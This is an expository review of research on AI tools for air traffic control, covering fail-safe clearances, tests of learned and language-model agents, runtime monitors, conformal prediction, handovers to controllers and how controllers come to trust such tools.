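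Controllers were handling uncertain trajectories long before anyone could simulate thousands of descents. They did it by ensuring separation instead of relying on an exact prediction. Carvell and colleagues call clearances that ensure separation in this way "fail-safe". Two of Bluebird's agents never lost separation in their tests but still failed on safety because they had not ensured it.

Suppose aircraft A is at 35,000 feet and must leave the sector at 25,000. Aircraft B is level at 30,000 feet on a track that crosses A's at a right angle. Both fly at 480 knots and will reach the crossing point in about 4.4 minutes. They will be within 5 miles of each other from 4.0 to 4.9 minutes from now. The tool predicts that A will descend at 2,000 feet per minute. After four minutes A would be at 27,000 feet, a comfortable 3,000 feet below B.

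The plan provides three times the required vertical distance. But if A descends 566 feet per minute slower than predicted, which was the average error in the July test, it will be at about 29,260 feet after four minutes. That is 740 feet below B, so the aircraft will have lost separation.

The controller can instead clear A to 31,000 feet and let it continue after B has passed. The rate of descent then doesn't matter, because A stays above B even if it starts late or descends slowly. If the radio fails, A levels off 1,000 feet above B. This clearance doesn't protect against a pilot who mishears the level and keeps descending, which is one reason pilots read clearances back.

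The safer plan takes longer and requires the controller to issue a second clearance. A reaches 31,000 feet after two minutes and then flies level for 2.9 minutes, or about 23 miles, using more thrust than in a continuous descent. It reaches 25,000 feet after 7.9 minutes instead of 5. If A reaches the sector boundary before then, it will be higher than agreed with the next controller.

Another solution is to turn B behind A. If B flies 20 degrees off its route for the 30 miles before the crossing and then returns at the same angle, it adds nearly 4 miles and half a minute to its flight. The aircraft then pass about 7 miles apart, and A can descend without stopping. This plan depends on the aircraft's speeds for only about four minutes, and a 12-knot error over that time amounts to 0.8 miles.

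An AI tool can follow the same approach by testing each possible clearance against many simulated outcomes and rejecting any that fails. The hard part is deciding which outcomes are plausible. If the set is too narrow, the tool will approve the direct descent in the example, but if it is too wide, the tool will keep aircraft so far apart that the sector cannot handle as much traffic. A thousand simulated descents without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only if they vary as real descents do.

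### Tests of learned agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent controls simulated traffic and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues point out that if the reward penalises only actual losses of separation, the agent can learn solutions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

Their own penalty starts earlier and equals (d/150 − 1) × exp(−(p/5)²), where d is the current distance between two aircraft in nautical miles and p is the closest distance the system predicts between them. For two aircraft 30 miles apart, the penalty is −0.06 if they should pass 8 miles apart, −0.29 at 5 miles and −0.68 at 2. This moves the agent towards ensuring separation, but p comes from a single predicted path, so a predicted distance of 8 miles gets the same penalty whether the prediction is reliable or uncertain.

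The researchers trained two agents to steer a pair of aircraft that stayed at one level. The first agent chose from five actions, such as turning the first aircraft 10 degrees left, and the software merged a series of small turns into one instruction. The second chose from 37 actions, including large turns. In 100 test runs with each agent, the aircraft lost separation once under the first agent and nine times under the second. With one failure in 100 runs, the first agent's true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. It also gave an average of 81 instructions in a 30-minute run, or nearly three a minute for only two aircraft.

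The team had already reduced that kind of overactivity in a simpler task, where the agent only had to keep two aircraft on their routes. Without a penalty for frequent instructions, the agent issued 113 per run and often alternated between left and right. With the penalty and merged turns, it issued about seven. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes such constant small adjustments as a common fault in learned agents that creates too much work for pilots.

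In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained agents to adjust the speeds of simulated air taxis on two crossing routes, then tested them in unfamiliar airspace with three new layouts. They ran 1,000 test episodes with three separately trained copies of each network. Their best design averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions (defined in the study as aircraft within 500 feet of each other) per episode.

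Losses of separation, defined here as aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other, were far more common. Summed over every pair of aircraft, the time spent too close together averaged 30 seconds per episode where three routes merged and 97 seconds where a crossing followed the merge. On randomly generated routes it averaged 1,569 seconds, and it reached 3,626 seconds with seven or more aircraft.

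Crowding and mixed speeds seem to have mattered more than unfamiliar routes. The average on the training layout was 1,016 seconds, much worse than on the first two new layouts. Those two were probably easier because every aircraft had a desired speed of 110 knots, while desired speeds in training ranged from 60 to 120. The agents also couldn't turn aircraft or change their altitude, which left them few ways to solve a difficult crossing.

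Language models can perform differently when they repeat a task, because they usually choose their words partly at random. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once and failed once at the same task, creating a training scenario with 30 aircraft.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller in the radio conversation from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco, running each set-up three times. Average similarity to the real controller's words varied little (standard deviation of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), but a conversation's average can stay the same while the mistakes move between instructions. The models were also often consistently wrong. An AI judge gave them about 4.1 out of 5 for brevity and for their use of callsigns, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction.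 A human expert who marked a sample of the replies scored them about a point higher, but also ranked correctness lowest.

Early mistakes could make later replies worse. Under the longest and strictest instructions, some models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply made the next more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, average similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.22. The simulated pilot followed a fixed script, so it could not question a bad reply as a real pilot might.

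This test covered radio conversation, not conflict resolution. Newer models may do better, but the models tested also lacked information that any controller would need, including the positions of other aircraft. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) addresses conflicts between small drones. It trains language models on simulated examples that follow consistent rules, in response to concerns about the models' reliability.

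An agent that performs well in clean simulations can fail when its data is corrupted. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) studied delivery drones that rely on satellite positioning and avoid each other by changing speed. They corrupted a share of the agents' observations, shifting positions by up to 60 metres in whichever direction would do the most harm. An agent with ordinary training kept near-collisions close to zero until about 25% of observations were corrupt, and an agent trained with corrupted data did so until about 35%. At 95%, the ordinary agent averaged about 18 near-collisions per run, compared with about 5 for the agent trained with corrupted data.

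To encourage consistency directly, the researchers penalized the second agent during training for choosing differently when the data were corrupt than when they were clean. On its own, this penalty made the agent worse, with many near-collisions even on clean data. It helped only when they also kept the agent close to an earlier version that already flew safely.

Zongo and colleagues also proved a limit on how much corrupted data can reduce the agent's expected long-term score. The loss is at most γR/(1 − γ) × Q × √(2B), where R is the share of corrupted observations, Q is the largest possible size of the score, and B measures how much corruption changes the agent's choices. The factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, was 0.99 in their experiments. With R at 35% and B as small as 0.0001, the formula allows a loss of almost half of Q. This limit is too loose to show that a particular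 sector would be safe.

The experiment also drew a new, independent error each second. A deliberate attack on satellite positioning can instead shift the reported position slowly and smoothly, and the researchers expect their method to help less against that. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) explores safeguards that work while the agent is operating, alongside robust training or in place of it. These safeguards would have to work despite a gap in the agent's information. The agent receives positions, headings and speeds, but no measure of how many of them are wrong, so it issues the same kinds of speed command whether 5% or 50% of its data are corrupt.

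## Detecting the tool's limits and telling the controller

Zongo and colleagues tested a drone agent whose commands looked much the same on good and bad data, so nothing indicated when someone should take over. To make a tool's limits detectable, developers have to state the conditions it can handle. The tool then needs software that checks whether those conditions hold and estimates how wrong each output might be. When the tool reaches a limit, it has to warn the controller or withhold its output early enough for the controller to do the task instead. If any of these steps fails, the controller may rely on output that no evidence supports.

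### Declaring the operational design domain

EASA uses "operational design domain" for the operating conditions of a single AI component. It calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain", although carmakers use "operational design domain" for those too. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the component's domain must be more detailed than the system's. It has to include the range of each input and how often different values occur, because developers use it to choose training data and check that the data are complete.

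A system's domain can easily differ from that of its components. Project Bluebird's descent model, for example, leaves out descents that controllers have restricted. If a conflict detector uses it in a sector with many such descents, the system's domain includes flights outside the model's domain, and the designers need another way to predict them. Werner and colleagues ask developers to write out scenarios in which the system is outside its operating conditions, including what it falls back on.

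In *Towards an Operational Design Domain for Safe Human-AI Teaming*, Stefani, Jameel and colleagues (2024) drafted an initial operational design domain for a digital partner that helps air traffic controllers detect and resolve conflicts. They then simulated conflicts inside and outside that domain.

A tool can also be weak within its declared domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes such gaps to missing or faulty training data and to poor learning from the available data. For example, Bluebird's model covers the Beechcraft King Air 200 but was trained on few of its descents.

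### Monitoring whether conditions are still inside the domain

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor that run alongside a model:

- A design-domain monitor compares current conditions with the declared ones. For a conflict detector, it might notice that a storm has entered the sector.
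- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. It might flag an aircraft that is climbing faster than any in the training set.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or output, such as a predicted path that no aircraft could fly.

They tested one monitor of each kind on a program that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The program got 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images wrong. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

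| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (share of all images) | Right results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Errors were only slightly less common among the images that passed than in the full set. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

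The monitors also missed unfamiliar cases. When the researchers added a medium level of "frosted blur" to the images, the program's error rate rose to 38.6%, and the two monitors tested on these images caught only 29% of the errors. With mild random noise, they rejected practically every image, although the program was still right on 68% of them. The out-of-distribution monitor checked only brightness, saturation, edges and a measure of image complexity, and medium frosted blur probably left these close to normal. A traffic monitor that checked each aircraft's speed and level separately could have the same weakness. It might pass a group of aircraft flying at ordinary speeds and levels along very unusual routes around a storm.

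Some declared conditions may have no sensor to check them. The runway program's domain required clear daylight, but the image data contained no weather information, so the design-domain monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle. Runway images are very different from radar tracks, and the monitors were deliberately simple, so the percentages don't carry over to air traffic control. Still, a buyer should ask for the last column of the table as well as the share of errors caught.

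### Calibrated confidence

A monitor accepts or rejects an input, but a tool can also attach a level of confidence to each output. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90% are right.

Checking how often a tool is correct takes many cases. If its true rate is 90%, a batch of 100 outputs will usually contain between 84 and 96 correct ones, just by chance. A batch with 85 correct outputs is therefore consistent with a true rate of either 90% or 80%.

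Like accuracy, calibration can be good overall but poor in storms, so developers need to check it separately for each type of weather and traffic.

Neural networks don't produce calibrated confidence automatically. Dario and colleagues note that they are often highly confident when wrong. Some models learn to predict their own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) describes one for arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea, which gives each landing time as a bell curve, with a most likely time and a spread. The paper acknowledges that the real distribution of landing times may have more than one peak. For example, an aircraft might either fly straight in or make a four-minute loop first. A single bell curve could then be centred between those two times, when the aircraft is unlikely to land.

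### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a bell curve by setting an error margin directly from past errors. It works with any prediction model. The developers keep back some cases that the model did not train on, compare its predictions with what happened, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to alert during test flights, gives the rule for choosing the margin:

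k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

Here N is the number of past cases, ε is the share of misses the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. The margin is the kth smallest error. With 99 past cases and 90% coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 600 feet and the model predicts an aircraft will be at 31,000 feet, the tool reports a range of 30,400 to 31,600 feet.

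If the next case is like the past ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error.

High coverage requires a lot of data. For the margin to miss only one case in 1,000, the developers need at least 999 past cases, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

The promised 90% is also an average over all cases, so coverage in storms can be much lower. Developers can calculate a separate margin for storms if they have enough storm cases.

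A margin for one moment doesn't cover a whole flight path. To be 90% sure that an aircraft stays within its margins at each of ten one-minute steps, a cautious designer can require 99% at every step. With 99 past flights, that means using the largest past error at each step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that such margins can be far too wide. It instead gives each past path a single score, with different weights for errors at different times. Designers can then apply the ranking rule to whole paths, which usually gives tighter margins.

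### When future cases differ from past ones

Conformal prediction assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled without changing the statistics. A new season, route or aircraft type can break this assumption. For example, suppose a tool's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and its developers set a 90% margin in summer. If winter winds double the size of every error, the same margin covers only about 59% of cases, but the tool still reports 90%.

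*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two ways to adjust the margin by giving past cases different weights. If storms made up 5% of the past cases but make up 30% of today's, each past storm case can count six times as much. This works only if storms still produce the same kinds of error and someone knows today's share of storms. If conditions are changing gradually in an unknown way, developers can give recent cases more weight.

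Another method, adaptive conformal prediction, updates the margin while the tool is in use, usually by widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines adaptive conformal prediction with margins that can be wider on one side of the prediction than the other, which suits aircraft that are late more often than early.

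*Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* tested an adaptive method on about two years of data from the Dutch air traffic control provider. The full forecasting system gave much narrower ranges than a simpler statistical margin did, and its coverage was closer to the target. However, the system was forecasting how many aircraft would arrive, which is easy to check afterwards.

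Conflicts are harder to learn from because if a tool predicts one and the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody finds out whether the two aircraft would have lost separation. An adaptive tool can still learn from flights that received no new clearance, but those are not a typical sample. The tool also has to make some bad predictions before it adjusts.

Developers can instead widen the margin in advance to allow for a certain amount of change, which they must choose before seeing how much occurs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does this, but its method can't give a valid margin if there is too little data, or the expected change is too large, for the accepted failure rate.

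### Abstaining and handing back the task

When a tool reaches a limit, it can show its output with a warning or abstain, which means giving no output for that case. Abstaining on one aircraft is much less disruptive than shutting down. In a sector with 20 aircraft, the controller has to compare 19 pairs if the tool abstains on one aircraft, and all 190 if it shuts down. But a monitor that rejects too many aircraft can return most of the work to the controller. If it rejects eight of the 20, close to the 41% of images that Dario's monitors rejected, the controller has to check 124 pairs.

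The tool also has to hand back the task in time. Suppose two airliners are approaching head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots, and other traffic blocks the levels above and below. If the controller turns one of them by 30 degrees, the turn must take effect about 72 seconds before they would meet to keep them 5 miles apart. The controller might need 20 seconds to notice the warning and find the aircraft, 40 to work out a solution, and 15 to issue the clearance and hear it read back. The handover then has to begin about 147 seconds before the aircraft would meet, or 129 seconds before loss of separation, so a handover two minutes before loss of separation is slightly too late. These human times are illustrative, and a controller who has not been following the traffic would probably need longer.

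*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) measured lead times for a system that coordinates aircraft without a controller. The system produced 93.5% of its advisories at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict. A cruising jet covers almost 5 nautical miles in that time. Thirty-five seconds might be enough for an aircraft that receives the advice directly, but not for a controller who first has to understand the situation. Some short warnings are unavoidable because the system doesn't plan around an aircraft with priority until that aircraft declares its priority.

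Early warnings therefore require a forecast of when the tool will reach a limit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes a design for power grids in which an AI agent sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. An air traffic control tool could use the weather forecast to warn that a storm will take three flights outside the tool's domain in 15 minutes.

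The controller's workload also matters, because bad weather can push a tool outside its domain just when the controller is busiest. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) designed CODA, an assistant that uses current and predicted demand to decide when to offer help. Controllers can veto its actions and return to manual work. Workshops with expert controllers shaped its rules for timing handovers, but the paper does not test whether those rules improve performance. CODA leaves separation entirely to the controller, so it avoids the most urgent kind of handover.

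Workload predictions also contain errors. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) used conformal prediction to give a range of workload ratings, with an accepted error rate of 5%. In its example from one test participant, the workload rating fell outside the predicted range at several points.

### What people do with confidence and explanations

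Even well-calibrated confidence may not improve decisions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Each student used a simple display for half of the missions and a more transparent one for the other half. The transparent display had bar charts showing how the aid had calculated each score, so students could see if it had left out a factor such as rain.

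About half of the students also saw the aid's advice labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was right at exactly those rates.

The transparent display helped students accept correct advice but didn't help them catch bad advice. Among students who saw no confidence labels, acceptance of correct advice rose from 85% with the simple display to 91% with the transparent one, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.70. With the labels, it rose from 87% to 91%, an effect of 0.57. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Students rejected 72% of the aid's wrong recommendations with the simple display and 73% with the transparent one.

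The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. They changed how willing students were to agree with the aid, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the aid was labelled highly confident, students accepted 91% of its correct advice, compared with 87% when it was labelled somewhat confident. But they rejected only 64% of its wrong advice, compared with 74%. These effects were small to medium, with d between 0.31 and 0.47.

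A confidence label may help more if it points to a clear action. Tatasciore and colleagues compare their result with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which a confidence display made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it. A 60% label is harder to use because the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a person who can't check it does better to accept it. A tool could also reasonably withhold advice that is usually wrong.

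*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task to test how explanations work when reliability varies. The 193 participants, who were students and members of the public, each completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. One display showed the aid's final scores, and the other also showed how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate.

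With the less detailed display, people using the 65% aid accepted good advice much less often than people using the 90% aid (effect size 1.06). With the fuller display, this difference was no longer statistically significant. The explanations seem to have helped people recognise good advice from an aid that was often wrong.

The explanations protected people less against bad advice when the aid was usually right. With the fuller display, people rejected 76% of the 65% aid's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the 90% aid's, an effect size of 0.43. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the explanations less closely when the aid had a good record, but they did not track eye movements. This result is less certain than the one for good advice because each person with the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, and the overall test for an interaction between reliability and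 transparency was not significant.

These results apply only partly to controllers. The participants were novices with a single task, all the relevant information was on the screen, and they learned after each mission whether the aid had been right. Controllers are experts who do several things at once and often never find out whether an alert was necessary. An operational aid should also be wrong far less often than one time in four, which would give controllers less practice in spotting errors.

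Some of the differences could favour confidence displays. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms helped in experiments where people also had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to check the advice. Studies with experts in nuclear control rooms, ship navigation and other fields have generally found that transparency improves performance. The warning about reliable aids probably applies to controllers too, but the effect sizes shouldn't be used to predict how many errors controllers would catch.

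### The MAHALO experiments

MAHALO, a European research project, tested explanations with working controllers, and also tested whether they preferred advice that matched their own style. Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

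The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an AI agent that handled routine tasks and suggested a turn for each conflict. Each suggestion came from one of three models, based on the controller's own earlier solutions, the group's solutions, or an optimisation that ignored controllers' preferences. The agent gave one of three levels of explanation. The simplest showed only the suggested heading. The next added a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, and the fullest added text that included the agent's target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

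In one scenario, Italian controllers agreed most with the optimised advice. They changed its planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice. Swedish controllers in the same scenario agreed about equally with personal and optimised advice, and less with group advice. In their other scenario, the Swedish controllers clearly preferred both personal and group advice to optimised advice.

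The optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the scenario, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10 miles. Westin and colleagues found that controllers generally responded better when the planned separation was close to the one they usually chose, so letting controllers set their preferred separation might achieve much of what a personal model is meant to do.

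The personal models were also weak, because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time and there was too little data to train a reliable network for each person. The researchers instead built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions. In an earlier experiment, 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often than other advice, and responded to them faster. Replays match a person's style more closely than MAHALO's models could. However, advice that copies a controller may also repeat that controller's mistakes.

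More explanation had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, though if anything acceptance tended to fall. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped controllers see when the agent was aiming for a different separation from their own. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers who usually chose a separation similar to the agent's changed the optimised advice by a median of 0 miles, compared with 2.57 miles for the others. Lower acceptance is not a failure if the explanation helped controllers make an informed choice.

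The study can't show whether those choices were better, because it measured responses such as agreement and acceptance, not whether controllers caught wrong advice. The groups were small, and the Italian controllers could modify advice but not reject it. The simulation also paused after each decision for ratings, so controllers were under less time pressure than in a real sector. The European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, reports that controllers were open to using the system but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

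### The time an explanation takes

Reading an explanation is worth the time if it replaces a slower check. In Gegoff's experiment, the fuller display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. In Tatasciore's experiment, the more transparent display cut it from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds. Participants would otherwise have had to do more of the calculations themselves. Gegoff and colleagues think that using symbols and charts instead of text also helped.

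Explanations may save controllers less time, since they can often judge a suggested turn at a glance. MAHALO found no significant effect of explanation level on response time. Reading 40 explanations an hour, at five seconds each, would take a controller more than three minutes. It would probably be better to show tactical controllers the planned separation and any aircraft the tool left out, with more detail on request. Veyrié and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their workshops and made CODA's explanations short and selective.

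A planner with several minutes to decide could use more detail. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. This may make operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little, but it also gives them more to read. In air traffic control, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* still lists two open questions for studies with users: how much information to present and what the procedure for overriding the agent should be.

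All of these explanations accompany advice, so they can't help with a conflict the tool has missed. When the conflict list is empty, the most useful information is which aircraft the tool has excluded, because the controller still has to compare those by eye.

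## How controllers decide when to trust a tool

A controller who sees an alert, or an empty conflict list, has only seconds to decide whether to check it. Confidence labels and explanations can help, but the decision also depends on what the controller has come to expect after months of using the tool.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a tool expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust as well as on workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill.

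Controllers don't always rely on a tool they trust. Suppose a planner can check a proposed flight level for conflicts by entering it into a tool, which takes ten seconds. The planner may trust the answer completely and still check an easy case by eye, because that is faster.

People also rely on tools they don't much trust. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs* (2022) argues that it can make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important. A controller dealing with an engine failure might rely on a mediocre conflict detector to monitor the quiet half of the sector, without trusting it any more than before.

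Assessing whether controllers use a tool appropriately requires measuring both what they believe about it and how they use it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback about an AI's performance can fail: people may not change their stated belief about the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep using the AI as before. A survey would miss the third failure, and more feedback might not fix it because the controllers already know about the problem. They may need a clearer link between the belief and an action, such as a rule to compare climbing aircraft by eye.

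### What trust is based on

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. For a conflict detector, performance is its record, such as how many of last month's alerts were real. Process is how it works, for example whether it uses standard climb rates. Purpose is what its designers meant it for. If they built it to help a planner look 20 minutes ahead, a tactical controller who relies on it for last-minute warnings is using it for something they didn't intend.

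Trust that depends only on a good record is fragile. After a missed conflict, a controller who knows nothing else about the tool can't tell whether the miss was a rare error or the first of many. A controller who knows that the tool assumes standard climb rates may realise that the aircraft was unusually heavy, and go on trusting the tool with level traffic.

People sometimes trust a tool before they know its track record, though. Lee and See describe a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators had read what the automation was for. Their trust depended first on faith, and only later on the automation's dependability and predictability. A briefing on a new air traffic control tool could have the same effect, so controllers might trust the tool most at the start, before they have much evidence of how well it works.

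A controller's trust can also match a tool's average reliability but be wrong for each type of alert. Suppose half of a tool's alerts concern pairs of level aircraft, and 90% of those are real. The other half involve a climbing aircraft, and only 50% of those are real. A controller who expects 70% of alerts to be real, whatever their type, is right on average, but trusts the alerts about level aircraft too little and those about climbing aircraft too much. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a tool's functions, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in what the tool can do from one moment to the next. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lacked temporal specificity. They did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

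Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 studies to explain why trust varies so much. They divided it into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, culture and personality among the influences on it.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the weather or how confident the person feels at that moment.
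- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that it has an initial part, formed before first use, and a dynamic part that changes during use.

Suppose two controllers receive the same new conflict detector. Only one of them likes automation in general, but both have read that the detector did well in trials. After a month of spurious alerts, both trust it less. When a storm arrives, the controller who feels less sure of their own scanning trusts the detector more than they did that morning, although the storm has probably made it less accurate.

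A provider has the most influence over learned trust, which it can shape through training and tool design. Choosing sceptical controllers may not help. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers noticed 18.7%.

### Colleagues and institutions

Controllers already judge each other in a similar way. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) report further findings from their UK field study, including how controllers adapt to the colleague they are working with. UK controllers work in a "watch", a group that follows the same shift pattern. When the next sector's controller is an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more of the coordination unspoken and use shortcuts that move aircraft through faster and save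 fuel. With someone newly qualified, they work more formally and state their intentions explicitly.

Controllers place some trust even in colleagues they don't know, because they trust the training and sector-by-sector validation that every colleague has passed. Procter and Rouncefield call this institutional trust, as opposed to the interpersonal trust that comes from working together. An approved AI tool would benefit from institutional trust too. But Lee and See warn that trust based on rules for normal operation can collapse when a situation is abnormal. If a storm takes a tool outside its approved conditions, a controller who has no experience with it and trusted it only because it was approved no longer has a reason to trust it.

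People may also feel more responsible for what a tool does than for what a colleague does. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or, in another condition, to what they believed was a human operator. The same software ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with automation, possibly because they felt fully responsible for what it did but thought a human partner would share the blame. If controllers feel the same way about AI tools, they may demand more evidence from a tool than from a colleague with the same record.

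### Trust contours

When ethnographers studied UK control rooms in the early 1990s, trust in tools hardly came up, perhaps because controllers worked mainly with radar and paper strips. It came up often in the later study by Procter and Rouncefield, where controllers had software that predicted conflicts and trusted it more in some situations than in others.

Procter and Rouncefield compare a controller's trust in a tool to the contours on a map. Trust in a conflict detector might be high for two aircraft in level flight, lower for a climb, and very low for a climb near a storm. One controller said of a low-trust situation, "I've been caught out here before." This pattern resembles the specific trust that Lee and See recommend, but controllers work out for themselves when to trust the tool and keep revising those judgments.

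Controllers draw on several kinds of knowledge, illustrated here with invented examples. A controller may remember that alerts about departures from a particular airport are usually false alarms. A colleague may add that the tool reacts late when a pilot descends "when ready". A controller who knows how the tool works can also spot a weakness before it causes trouble. The conflict detection that Procter and Rouncefield describe uses the clearances that controllers have issued, so it could easily be wrong about an aircraft whose new heading nobody has entered yet. When in doubt, a controller can compare the tool with another one. This check is weaker if both tools use the same trajectory predictor, because they will tend to agree even when the prediction is wrong.

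Training also teaches controllers never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. If they followed this rule by repeating everything a tool does, the tool would save them no work. Procter and Rouncefield also report that controllers could not handle today's traffic without such tools. In practice, controllers always keep some independent evidence in view and check more closely only in cases where they have learned to be careful.

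How much this saves depends on where the errors are. Suppose 10 of a tool's 100 outputs are wrong, and eight of those errors are among 20 outputs that a controller recognises as doubtful. The controller can find those eight by checking only the 20 doubtful outputs. If the errors were scattered at random, checking 20 outputs would find about two. So if two tools are equally accurate, the one whose errors follow a pattern can be easier to work with. Improving the tool reduces the number of doubtful cases, but it doesn't remove the need to check as long as the training rule stands.

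The map is also less complete than it seems to controllers, because they learn far more from spurious alerts than from missed conflicts. Procter and Rouncefield did not compare the controllers' maps with records of where the tools failed, so their study is good evidence that controllers have such maps but weaker evidence that the maps are accurate.

### Railway signallers and route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) collected some figures on selective checking for *Understanding Is Key* by watching 21 railway signallers at four UK centres. All had at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which goes first when some are late. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, block it from part of the track, or set a route themselves before it does.

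The researchers recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. They ran 24 of these sessions, watching three people twice.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Not signalling | 22% | 4% | 66% |

Signallers often sat back and watched, but sat up when they expected to intervene. They didn't stop checking altogether, and nobody left the desk for three minutes or more.

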